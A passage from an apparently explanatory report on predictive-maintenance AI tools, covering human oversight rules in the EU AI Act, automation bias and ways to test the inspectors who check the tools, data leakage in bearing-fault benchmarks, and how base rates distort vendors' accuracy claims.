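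An experienced analyst helped evaluate MindRAG, and the preliminary results suggested that it gave useful support in handling alarms. They don't establish how often it would dismiss a real fault. The researchers left the maintenance decision with the analyst because estimating a fault's severity and the machine's remaining life still depends largely on expertise. MindRAG has no reliable model of how a fault will develop, so it suggests when to do maintenance by comparing the fault with earlier ones. The 2026 live trial also left every action to people.

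Another use is to tidy up the recorded findings, which technicians often write as free text full of abbreviations and spelling mistakes. In *A Comparative Benchmark of Large Language Models for Labelling Wind Turbine*, Malyi, Shek and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on more than 400 wind turbine maintenance logs. For each log, the model had to choose the maintenance type from up to 16 labels and the problem type from up to 26.

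The researchers had no labels checked by experts, so they scored the other models by how closely they matched OpenAI's GPT-5. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity into one number with a maximum of 1. OpenAI's o3 came closest, with an average of 0.83, followed by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with 0.80. Four smaller models that ran on a laptop scored between 0.62 and 0.64.

These scores measure agreement with GPT-5, which may have been wrong. GPT-5's label matched the most common label among the models 80% of the time, the second-lowest rate of any model. This could be because it labeled the logs more accurately than the others or because it made more mistakes.

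All the models did better at naming the problem than the type of maintenance, where the line between a repair and a replacement can be unclear. For o3, the scores were 0.89 and 0.77. The models also differed in how well their reported confidence matched their scores. o3 scored 0.91 on labels it gave with high confidence and 0.50 on those it gave with low confidence, so a company could send the low-confidence logs to a person. That would not work with Microsoft's Phi-4, which scored only 0.64 on its high-confidence labels.

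Malyi and colleagues recommend that the model suggest a label and a technician or other expert confirm it, because the models they discuss are imperfectly accurate and overconfident. Those models date from mid-2025, and current ones would probably do better. The researchers' belief that a human check would keep accuracy "near-perfect" is also doubtful, because experts can disagree about labels. In an earlier study they cite, two expert organisations labelled the same turbine data, and for some subsystems the failure rates calculated from the two sets of labels differed by more than 300%.

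The technician who did the work is probably the best person to confirm a label, and the best time is while the part is still on the bench. An expert who reads the log a year later has only the short entry that the model was also given.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the company that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

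Neither article requires anyone to inspect a machine, so an analyst with the right training and the power to overrule the tool could meet the requirement from a desk.

Whether a maintenance tool is high-risk depends mostly on whether it is a "safety component". The Act covers safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It also covers safety components of products that need a third-party safety assessment under certain EU laws.

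*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, clarified the definition. A component counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A tool that a company uses solely to improve efficiency or performance does not count unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The European Commission's draft guidelines, which predate the amendment, place typical predictive maintenance outside the high-risk class. One example is a tool that predicts maintenance needs on gas pipelines, where the existing safety systems keep working independently of the tool. The Commission describes another example, a tool for road infrastructure, as only one of several precautions and not essential for safe operation.

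The line between safety components and other tools is not entirely clear, because the Commission treats a system that detects heavy objects on weak bridges as high-risk, even though it calls that system an additional safeguard too. The argument that the tool is not a safety component also assumes that the other safeguards stay in place, so an operator that cut back its inspections because it trusted the tool would weaken that argument.

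The high-risk rules apply to infrastructure from 2 December 2027 and to product safety components from 2 August 2028. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but suppliers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Article 14 does not apply directly to safety components of aircraft, trains or, since the July amendment, machinery. EU lawmakers intend to write the Act's requirements into the separate laws for those products instead. The EU wants the new rules for machinery to apply by 2 August 2028. Those rules would cover most industrial pumps, but only if the tool that monitors them counts as a safety component.

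Companies that use AI systems of any risk class must already take measures to help their staff understand AI, taking into account the staff's training and the setting in which they use it. The law does not require companies to guarantee any particular level of knowledge, so a company can comply without testing whether its analysts can recognise a wrong alert.

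## How people respond to algorithmic advice, and how to test their checking

The pump calculations assumed that an inspector finds 70% of faults whether or not the tool has already assessed the pump. But the tool's result can change where an inspector looks and what they conclude, so testing the tool and the inspector separately doesn't show how well the two work together.

### Accepting wrong advice

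Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it takes two forms: people act on a system's wrong advice, and they overlook problems the system fails to flag.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These gaps may overstate how much wrong suggestions hurt accuracy compared with no advice, because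 correct suggestions may have improved it.

Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI markings. When the AI marked something harmless, the share of scans rated unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones, though each figure comes from only 30 readings.

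The evidence for automation bias is weaker when people do their normal jobs. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four used experts on realistic tasks, while five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the result. People can also err by rejecting correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared West Point cadets with the general public and found that both groups did this more often than they followed wrong advice.

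People are most likely to accept wrong advice when they see the verdict first and disagreeing takes extra work. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Participants who had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one accepted more wrong figures than the others, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others.

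A maintenance form creates a similar imbalance if technicians have to give a reason only when they overrule the tool. Requiring a short reason whether they accept or overrule it would remove the imbalance and still leave a record of every override.

### Silence, rare faults and lost practice

Inspectors who visit only the flagged pumps can't find the faults the tool missed, and those who also visit the unflagged pumps may look less carefully if they know the tool didn't flag them. If trust in the tool halved an inspector's sensitivity on the 935 unflagged pumps, the inspector would find on average 1.4 of the four failing pumps instead of 2.8, and each extra fault found would take 668 inspections instead of 334.

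The rarity of failures makes this worse. About one unflagged pump in 234 is failing, so an inspector who visits 50 a week will come across one roughly every five weeks. After a long run of healthy pumps, inspectors tend to expect the next one to be healthy too.

People can also miss something obvious because they are looking for something else. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The researchers had inserted a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule into the last scan, and about 83% of the radiologists failed to notice it. An inspector sent to check a bearing alert could walk past a leaking seal in the same way. The experiment is weaker evidence of how inspectors miss a fault they are looking for when it is rare.

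Inspectors can lose skill if the tool takes over most of their practice. An inspector who only confirms alerts sees 65 pumps instead of 1,000 and has far fewer chances to learn how healthy pumps vary. Under the "believe the extreme" rule, the inspector sees only borderline cases and gets little practice with very healthy or badly worn pumps.

The evidence on skill loss is thin. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people who went back to working alone after using AI were less motivated and more bored. That is a reason for concern, but motivation and boredom aren't measures of skill. To measure skill loss, a company would need to test its inspectors without the tool, both before and after adopting it.

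### When technicians ignore alerts

Alarm fatigue means that people respond less to alerts after receiving many false or unimportant ones. It is most likely when a system sends every alert directly to someone who also has other work. Herrmann found that the frequent false warnings at the German car plant risked reducing trust in the tool.

Harris and Yellen (2024), in *Decision-Making with Machine Prediction*, studied engine repairs on about 700 heavy trucks at a US consumer-goods company. Each truck typically produced about 4,000 sensor readings and 10 fault codes a day. A technician looked after 30 to 60 trucks, which meant 300 to 600 codes a day, and technicians said a very high share of them were false alarms. In March 2020 the company bought a tool that turned the same data into far fewer alerts.

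When the tool raised a high-severity alert, technicians repaired the engine in the same week only 36.6% of the time. The alerts still influenced them, raising the chance of a repair by 18 percentage points more than the same patterns in the raw data had before the tool arrived.

Ignoring nearly two thirds of the most serious alerts may have been good judgement rather than alarm fatigue. High-severity alerts appeared before 21.4% of breakdowns, and in 2.3% of the weeks when a truck did not break down. Fewer than 2% of truck-weeks included a breakdown, so these figures imply that only about one alert in seven preceded a breakdown. The share of alerts that reflected a real fault was probably higher, since repairs would have prevented some breakdowns. Even so, a technician who knew that a repair would be expensive that week could reasonably decide to wait.

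Harris and Yellen modeled the technicians' choices to separate the technicians' beliefs about risk from the cost of repairs. The forecasts implied by those choices improved from 0.598 to 0.704, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. The estimated savings were $240 to $480 per truck per year, or 85% of what better repair decisions could have saved.

The savings came from avoiding unnecessary repairs, not from preventing breakdowns. The company had bought the tool to identify high-risk trucks, but it proved more useful for showing technicians which trucks could wait. The savings estimate depends on the model, because the actual rates of repairs and breakdowns did not change significantly. The comparison also spans the pandemic, and repairs appear to have cost more in the later period.

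The lack of a high-severity alert was still weak evidence that a truck was sound. Based on the published rates, a truck without one had about a 1.4% chance of breaking down that week, compared with 1.7% for the whole fleet.

### Factory inspectors with and without explanations

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested 48 workers at a Siemens electronics factory in Switzerland. Each worker had 35 minutes to judge 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which were defective. All the workers saw a quality score from an AI tool, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap highlighting possible defects.

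The tool alone found 92.9% of the defects. Workers who saw only the score found 82.0%, and those who also saw the heatmap found 93.0%. Both groups took about five seconds per image.

The published rates imply that the tool was wrong about only five of the 200 images, missing two defects and raising three false alarms. Workers who saw only the score corrected about four of these errors but overruled about 13 correct verdicts, leaving about 13 errors each, more than twice as many as the tool. Workers with heatmaps corrected nearly all five errors and overruled about three correct verdicts, leaving about three errors each.

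The workers without heatmaps therefore trusted the tool too little. Nobody had told them how accurate it was, and knowing this might have helped. Workers with heatmaps had a particular spot to check, which they could compare with a reference image of a faultless board.

Every worker received wrong advice on the same five images, so the result for wrong advice may not apply to other kinds of error. The share of defective boards, 14%, was also higher than workers would normally see. Because no group worked without the tool, the experiment doesn't show whether the tool improved inspections.

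Senoner and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 113 radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. With heatmaps, the radiologists followed 82.1% of the tool's correct predictions, compared with 72.4% without them. They also overruled fewer of its wrong predictions, 50.8% instead of 57.7%, but that difference could be due to chance. Heatmaps reduced false alarms, but the radiologists found 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions with or without them, compared with 71.4% for the tool alone.

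### Is the combination better than either alone?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They measured differences in standard deviations so that they could compare results from different tasks. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better.

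When people were more accurate than the AI, combining the two beat either alone by 0.46, but when the AI was more accurate, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. In one set of experiments, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, but together they scored 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

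Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The analysis excluded simple predictive models, the kind of tool that most maintenance departments use.

These averages come from experiments in which the person and the AI usually worked on the same decision. If the tool is better than the inspector at detecting worn bearings, a company could instead let the tool judge the bearings and have the inspector look for faults the tool has no sensor for. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis used a fixed division of work like this, and their average gain of 0.22 was not statistically significant. The 2026 analysis found better results when people and AI divided the work,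 but it was not designed to show cause and effect.

### Wrong entries and missing ones

A wrong alert gives the inspector something specific to check, such as a pump bearing that turns out to be healthy. If the system misses a fault, the inspector has to search for it without knowing which pump has it or what kind of fault it is.

AI reviewers have the same difficulty. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), language models reviewed lists of answers after researchers had added two wrong entries or removed two correct ones. The models caught 71 to 86% of the wrong entries but only 10 to 15% of the missing ones.

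*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports a partial remedy for AI reviewers' tendency to miss omissions in doctors' notes. The best reviewer that gave each note an overall score flagged 8.3% of the notes with missing information and 6.5% of the complete ones. A method that first listed the facts in the consultation and then checked the note for each one flagged 24.6% and 2.7%, respectively.

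It is less clear that people have this difficulty. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors caught wrong and missing information at about the same rate, between a quarter and a third of each. Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues (2026) argue in *FlowExtract* that wrong entries are harder for people to catch because they look plausible. They base this on earlier research and did not test human reviewers. To limit wrong entries, their software, which converts maintenance flowcharts into searchable data, proposes a connection only when it has found an arrowhead. In tests, 85.5% of its proposed connections were right, but it found only 54.6% of the real ones.

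The disagreement may come partly from whether reviewers have a correct answer to compare against. Someone with the original flowchart can see that an arrow is missing, but an inspector has no list of the pumps that are really failing.

If people inspect only flagged pumps, the company should prefer a lower alert threshold, because inspectors can reject false alerts but won't see faults in pumps that weren't flagged. How far the company can lower the threshold depends on how many false alerts inspectors will tolerate. The lower threshold considered earlier would send the inspector to 215 pumps, of which only 19, or about one in 11, were failing. If inspectors began dismissing alerts without looking at the pumps, the company would lose the benefit of the lower threshold.

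Giving inspectors a checklist of particular faults for unflagged pumps would be closer to Fox and colleagues' method than asking them whether anything looks wrong. The checklist would need testing with real inspectors, because they might stop looking for faults that aren't on it.

### Testing the checkers

A company can test its inspectors by placing known faults, called seeded faults, among real items. Biro and colleagues ran a similar test in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained errors. According to a summary by Epocrates, the doctors sent 35 to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average.

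To test how well people check the tool's predictions about pumps, the company could fit worn bearings to machines that are out of service, or add recordings of past faults to an analyst's queue. Some of the tool's predictions have to be wrong, or the test can't show whether people correct its errors. Inspectors should know that tests happen but not when. Somebody has to keep a list of the planted faults and remove them all before the pumps go back into service.

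Suppose the company tests 240 pumps, 40 known to be faulty and 200 known to be healthy. It scores the tool alone, inspectors working without it, and inspectors who see its prediction first. The last row of the table shows the results if the company repaired every pump that either the tool or the unaided inspectors judged faulty. The results are invented, and the costs are the earlier $20,000 for a missed fault and $2,000 for an unnecessary repair.

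| Who decides | Faults found | Faults missed | False alarms | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 32 | 8 | 10 | $180,000 |
| Inspectors alone | 28 | 12 | 4 | $248,000 |
| Inspectors who see the tool's verdict | 33 | 7 | 6 | $152,000 |
| Either check, judged separately | 37 | 3 | 14 | $88,000 |

The inspectors who saw the verdict did better than the tool or the inspectors alone, so the company might conclude that its human check was working well. To find out, it needs to look at how they handled the tool's errors. Beck and colleagues use two measures for this:

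undercorrection = wrong verdicts that people accepted ÷ all wrong verdicts

overcorrection = correct verdicts that people rejected ÷ all correct verdicts

The tool gave 18 wrong verdicts, eight on failing pumps and ten on healthy ones. Suppose the inspectors found two of the eight missed faults and rejected five of the ten false alarms. They accepted the other 11 wrong verdicts, so undercorrection was 61%. They also rejected two of the tool's 222 correct verdicts, dismissing one real fault and judging one healthy pump to be failing, so overcorrection was 0.9%.

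Inspectors working without the tool found five of the eight faults it had missed, while those who saw its "healthy" verdict found only two. If the groups were otherwise alike, the verdict caused three of the second group's six misses, and inspectors would have missed the other three anyway. The company couldn't have separated these two causes without testing inspectors who didn't have the tool.

Eight missed faults are too few for a confident estimate, since finding two of them is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 3% to 65%. Testing more inspectors on the same eight would help only partly, because those faults might be unusually hard or easy to see, so the company also needs a wider range of faults. One pump in six is faulty in this test, compared with one in 50 in normal work, so inspectors may be more alert than usual. Adding a few seeded faults to each month's ordinary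 inspections would give slower but more realistic results.

When they are not being tested, inspectors can record their own judgement before they see the tool's, so that the tool doesn't influence it. They can then look at the tool's verdict and decide whether to change their minds, and the company can count how often the changes were right. If the accuracy of their first judgements fell over several years, that would suggest they were losing skill.

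*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) tested AI help as a later quality-control step for people who score sleep recordings. Scorers and the AI together usually did no better than the AI alone at identifying individual events, but often did better on the overall counts that matter to doctors. How far scorers moved towards the AI's scoring ranged from 10% to 78% on one measure. A team average could therefore hide inspectors who accept almost all or almost none of the AI's advice.

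In a blind second inspection, another inspector checks the pump without knowing any earlier verdict, whether from software or a colleague. People may defer to colleagues even more than to software. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reader was an AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI, at 80.8% against 85.0% with a person, because the AI raised more false alarms.

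A second inspection can miss some of the same faults as the first. In the *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, AI tools flagged 24 brain haemorrhages that the first radiologist had missed, and the second radiologist found 16 of them. The researchers did not review the 3,517 scans that both radiologists and all three tools had classed as negative, so they couldn't count any haemorrhages that everyone missed. Likewise, the company couldn't count any pump faults that both the inspectors and the prediction tool missed unless it took some unflagged pumps apart.

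### Which remedies work

Explanations helped workers at Siemens, who could compare the highlighted spot with a picture of a good board. For radiologists, explanations reduced false alarms but not missed lesions. The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations had no significant effect on average, while the 2026 one linked them to larger improvements over people working alone. The kind of explanation probably matters. A technician can take a measurement to check "high vibration at the outer-ring frequency", but may not be able to do that with a list of the model's most important inputs.

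Showing confidence scores has less support, since the 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect from it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites work by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. A company may do better to send low-confidence cases to an inspector automatically than to display a percentage and rely on someone to act on it.

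Training seems to reduce some errors more than others. Gil de Avalle and colleagues cite research in which training made people less likely to accept wrong output but did little to reduce omissions. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public (3.9% against 9.0%), but they were not similarly more willing to follow correct advice. The cadets differ from the public in many ways besides training, so the comparison is only suggestive.

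Knowledge of the task may matter more than warnings about bias. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the rules for reporting emissions. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no consistent difference, perhaps because it was only £0.75. People who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors, but they also rejected more correct figures.

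The case for rotating inspectors between aided and unaided work rests on reasoning rather than on any of these experiments. Rotation should keep manual skills in use and break up long runs of healthy machines, but it also takes people away from machines they know well. A company could rotate some of its inspectors for a year, then compare their unaided results on seeded faults with those of the other inspectors.

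## Why accuracy in development can fail to carry over to the field

The pump examples so far are based on an assumed sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 95% for the tool. A company usually gets such figures from the developer, who calculates them before the sale. Developers fit the model to one part of their data, the training data, and score it on the rest, the test data. The score is a good guide to the tool's accuracy in the field only if the test data differ from the training data as much as data from the company's own pumps will.

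### The same bearing in training and test data

Researchers often test fault-prediction tools for bearings on a public dataset from Case Western Reserve University (CWRU) in Ohio. Engineers there used electric sparks to make small pits, 0.007 to 0.028 inches wide, in the inner ring, the outer ring or a ball. They ran each damaged bearing in a motor rig and recorded about ten seconds of vibration at each of four loads. Matania, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Training Leakage in Evaluation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Condition-Based Maintenance*, count 416 recordings in the dataset but only 12 distinct faults.

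Suppose a developer cuts every recording into ten one-second segments, shuffles them all and keeps a fifth for testing. A damaged bearing with four recordings supplies 40 segments, of which about 32 go into training and eight into the test. This is a form of data leakage, in which the training data contain information that reveals the test answers. Each bearing has its own vibration pattern, which depends partly on how someone assembled the rig. Since each damaged bearing has only one fault, a model can identify the fault by recognising the bearing, without learning anything about pitted rings in general.

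Some developers train on three loads and test on the fourth, but the same bearings still appear in both the training and test sets. Putting all the recordings of each bearing in the same set avoids this, except for the healthy CWRU recordings made with no damaged bearing in the rig. Those all come from one pair of bearings, so splitting them in any way causes leakage, as Rosa, Braga and Silva (2024) point out in *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset*.

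Matania and colleagues tested two simple classifiers with different ways of splitting the data into training and test sets. Accuracy on the CWRU data was close to 90% when they shuffled the segments, but it fell below the score for always guessing the most common label when they kept each fault entirely in one set. They used only four basic features, so a better method might have kept more of its accuracy.

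Such a fall could also happen because holding some bearings back for the test leaves fewer to train on, which would make any model worse. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, ruled this out by keeping the trained model fixed and changing only the test recordings. For CWRU, they trained a neural network on three damaged bearings, one for each type of fault, at a single load. They then tested it on the last part of the same recordings, on the same bearings at other loads, and on bearings with pits of a different size. They ran similar experiments on data from Paderborn University in Germany and the University of Ottawa in Canada.

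The table shows the results for raw vibration signals. The score is the probability that the model ranks a random recording with a given fault above a random recording without it, averaged over the fault types. Guessing would score 50%.

| Dataset | Same recordings, later part | Same bearings, different load or severity | New bearings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWRU | 100% | 100% | 63% |
| Paderborn | 99% | 87% | 54% |
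| Ottawa | 100% | 90% | 87% |

The Ottawa score fell much less, probably because that dataset is more varied, with 20 bearings each recorded when healthy, slightly damaged and badly damaged. In a separate experiment, Vieira and colleagues found that training on more bearings raised the score even when the total amount of training stayed the same. A developer therefore can't make up for having few bearings by recording each one for longer.

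Leakage can also lead a developer to choose the wrong method. On new Paderborn bearings, the network scored 77% with one way of preparing the signal and 54% with another. On the recordings it had trained on, it scored 99% or more with both, so a leaky test would have hidden the difference.

With a proper split and careful tuning, the best method on CWRU scored 85%. When its threshold was set to catch 90% of inner-ring faults, it also reported an inner-ring fault in 27% of the recordings without one. The false-alarm rates for the other two fault types were 35% and 42%. Even at the lowest of these rates, a tool monitoring the company's 1,000 pumps would flag about 265 healthy pumps along with 18 failing ones.

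Most published results still come from tests in which information leaks between the training and test data. Vieira and colleagues checked 18 papers from 2025 and found that eight had split their data at random, nine had split it by a condition such as load, and one did not explain its split. All 18 reported scores above 94%, and five reported 100%. An earlier review they cite found the same kind of bias in 40 of 41 studies that used the CWRU dataset.

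A few papers report very high accuracy on Paderborn data with what seems to be a proper split, and it is not clear why. In *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026) had an AI agent rebuild three methods with published accuracies of 99.7 to 99.9%. The rebuilt methods reached 58 to 67% when one whole bearing of each class was held out for testing. Chen and colleagues could not get the original splits, so their tests may have differed from those in the original papers.

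All three methods mistook the inner-ring fault for an outer-ring fault. This error matters less in a workshop than in a benchmark because, as Matania and colleagues note, a technician would probably replace the whole bearing in either case.

### Faults made in a laboratory

A pit made artificially with a spark may not produce the same vibration as damage that develops through wear. In *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis*, Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik (2026) used the Paderborn dataset, which has both kinds of damage, to train models on artificial damage and test them on bearings worn out in accelerated life tests. The best model had an average F1 score of 0.64.

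The artificial damage may not be the main reason for the low score, since the test bearings were also new to the model. In another test, Knap and colleagues trained on both kinds of damage and held back four bearings for testing, and the best score was only 0.36. That test was somewhat harder because it had four classes instead of three, but the result suggests that an unfamiliar bearing is a serious obstacle however the damage arose.

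In Knap and colleagues' benchmark, the best models scored 0.99 to 1.00 on the CWRU bearing data when only the load changed between training and testing. They call the benchmark leakage-safe because no recording appears in both the training and test data. But in this test the same damaged bearings appear in both, which Vieira and colleagues would count as leakage.

Accelerated tests also differ from normal use. The bearings in Ksoulos and colleagues' study failed within three hours under heavy load, while a pump bearing may wear for years.

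### Far more faults than in a real fleet

Laboratory datasets often contain more faulty recordings than healthy ones, while only 2% of the company's pumps are failing. In a newer fleet, that share might be 0.2%. The table shows how the same tool would perform on 1,000 pumps in each case.

| Failing pumps | Faults found | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy with no alerts at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
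| 500 (balanced test set) | 400 | 25 | 94% | 87.5% | 50% |
| 20 (original fleet) | 16 | 49 | 25% | 94.7% | 98% |
| 2 (newer fleet) | 1.6 | 50 | 3% | 95.0% | 99.8% |

A developer could truthfully tell a company that precision was 94% on the balanced test set, even though the company's own precision would be 3%. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) shows algebraically that precision is roughly proportional to the base rate when faults are rare. To get back to one real alert in four, the company would have to cut the false alarms from 50 to about five without missing more faults, which requires a specificity of 99.5%.

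Overall accuracy moves the other way. Vieira and colleagues give the formula, which in this report's terms is:

accuracy = (sensitivity × base rate) + specificity × (1 − base rate)

When the base rate is low, the second term makes up almost the whole result, so accuracy mostly measures how well the tool passes healthy pumps. A tool that never raises an alert is therefore more accurate than the real one on both fleets. It would also be 96.7% accurate on the data in *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025).

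The base rate also changes what the company should do about an alert. With the costs used earlier, it should repair a pump without inspecting it if the chance of failure is above 23%. Flagged pumps in the original fleet have an average chance of failure of 25%, just above that limit. In the newer fleet the average is 3%, so the company should send an inspector first.

Tools that report a probability need a similar correction. Suppose a tool trained on equal numbers of failing and healthy pumps reports an 80% chance that a pump will fail, or odds of 4 to 1. The original fleet has 20 failing pumps for every 980 healthy ones, so the odds there are 4 × 20/980, a probability of about 7.5%. In the newer fleet, the probability is about 0.8%, which is low enough to leave the pump alone.

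Adjusting a fault detector for field use requires an estimate of the base rate of faults there, which a company may not have. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025) describes a detector for rocket engines that was trained on data in which 75% of cases were faulty. The paper shows how the alert threshold should change if only 15% of cases were faulty in use, but notes that the real figure seems difficult to estimate.

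These calculations assume that sensitivity stays at 80%. It may be lower in practice, because a working fleet has many early-stage faults, while test sets often contain well-developed ones.

### Few failures and unreliable records

Good maintenance leaves developers with few failures to learn from. *TokaMind for Power Grid* (2026) points out that factories replace bearings before they fail, so the recordings end just as the machine starts to become unstable.

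A large dataset can come from only a few machines. The 24 public datasets that Chen and colleagues used include one with three milling cutters and another with four bearings. Thousands of recordings from so few parts don't give a precise estimate of sensitivity. Even if a tool found 12 out of 12 different faults, its true sensitivity could be as low as about 74%.

Companies can look for more examples in their maintenance records, but the records are often wrong or incomplete. *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework* (2026) used a language model to relabel 16,316 wind turbine records. The relabelling changed the maintenance type in 24.5% of them, and 21% did not contain enough information to identify how the part had failed.

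Errors like these affect the tool's score as well as its training. Suppose the records list 30 pumps as failures, but ten of them were healthy pumps that technicians overhauled as a precaution. A perfect tool would flag only the 20 that were really failing, so its measured sensitivity would be 67%. A tool that instead predicted when technicians tend to replace bearings, perhaps from running hours, could score higher.

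### Other machines and sites

A fault-prediction model can lose accuracy at a new site because the bearings, sensors, mountings and background noise may differ. *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (2026) merged ten bearing datasets, split them at random into training and test data, and reached 99.4% accuracy at identifying which of five conditions a bearing was in. When each dataset in turn was held out for testing and the model was trained on the other nine, accuracy ranged from 20% to 63% and was below 50% in nine of the ten tests.

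The model seemed better at telling faulty bearings from healthy ones, with 63 to 91% accuracy on the unseen datasets, but these results are weaker than they look. About 71% of the recordings in the merged test set were faulty, so a model that always reported a fault would have scored 71% there. Five of the ten results were below that figure, although the comparison is inexact because the share of faults differs between datasets.

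Adding up to five labelled recordings from the new machine for each fault type, at each of up to three operating conditions, raised accuracy on one dataset from 20% to 96%, but on two others accuracy stayed at or below about 60%. The developers chose these recordings by fault type and operating condition, not by bearing, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising individual bearings rather than their faults. A company would also lack recordings of faults that its own bearings had not yet developed.

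Another approach is to build a separate model for each type of machine. Chen and colleagues gave AI agents two hours to do this for each task, then tested the results on machines or operating conditions that the agents had not seen. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, reducing error by an average of 43% compared with a simple baseline. Only six of 30 versions of published methods beat its designs.

Local data mattered more than general knowledge. When the agent had to plan its method before seeing any data, its score fell from 44 to about 30. Nearly one in ten of its models was worse than the baseline, so a company would still have to test each one. Even a model that passes may become less accurate as the machines and sensors change.

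### Questioning a claim of "95% accurate"

The pump tool is about 95% accurate on both fleets, but three quarters of its alerts are false on one fleet and 97% are false on the other. A buyer should therefore ask how many failing machines were in the test, how many of them the tool detected, and how many healthy machines it flagged.

The buyer also needs to know which machines these were and whether any had supplied training data. Many companies organise their data by sensor and don't record which bearing was fitted at the time. Vieira and colleagues suggest testing on sensors that the developer left out of training. Leaving out a whole group of sensors or an entire machine is safer, because a sensor can pick up vibration from neighbouring bearings. If the tool is meant for new sites, the test should use sites that supplied no training data.

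A vendor should be able to name the reference check, the examination that established which pumps were failing. A workshop teardown is much better evidence than a line in a maintenance log. If nobody examined the unflagged pumps, the vendor cannot know how many faults the tool missed.

Lead time can change the result too. Suppose the tool finds 16 of the 20 failing pumps, but six of the alerts come less than a week before the failure. If a new bearing takes a week to arrive, only ten alerts are early enough, and the useful sensitivity is 50% instead of 80%.

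How accurately a method appears to predict remaining life can depend on the scoring rule. In a well-known set of simulated aircraft engines, researchers usually treat any engine with more than 125 flights left as having 125. Chen and colleagues rebuilt four published methods and found that three had average errors of about 14 to 19 flights under this rule. When they built and scored the methods using the true remaining life, all four had errors of 31 to 37 flights on the same engines. Errors were still 25 to 34 flights for engines within 125 flights of failure, so the difference was not only due to engines with more life left.

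Finally, a false-alarm rate is hard to interpret unless it covers a stated period. A 5% rate gives 49 false alerts if the tool assesses the original fleet once, but about 2,500 a year if it reassesses the fleet every week and its errors are independent. The vendor should give the number of false alerts per pump per year, at the same threshold that produced the quoted sensitivity. Otherwise the vendor could quote the sensitivity from a low threshold and the false-alarm rate from a high one.

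## How to measure a tool's accuracy in the field

A supplier's accuracy figures come from other companies' machines, so the company has to run a field test to learn how the tool performs on its own 1,000 pumps. It should write down the rules before the test starts, because anyone who writes them afterwards can pick the ones that give the best score.

### Setting up the test

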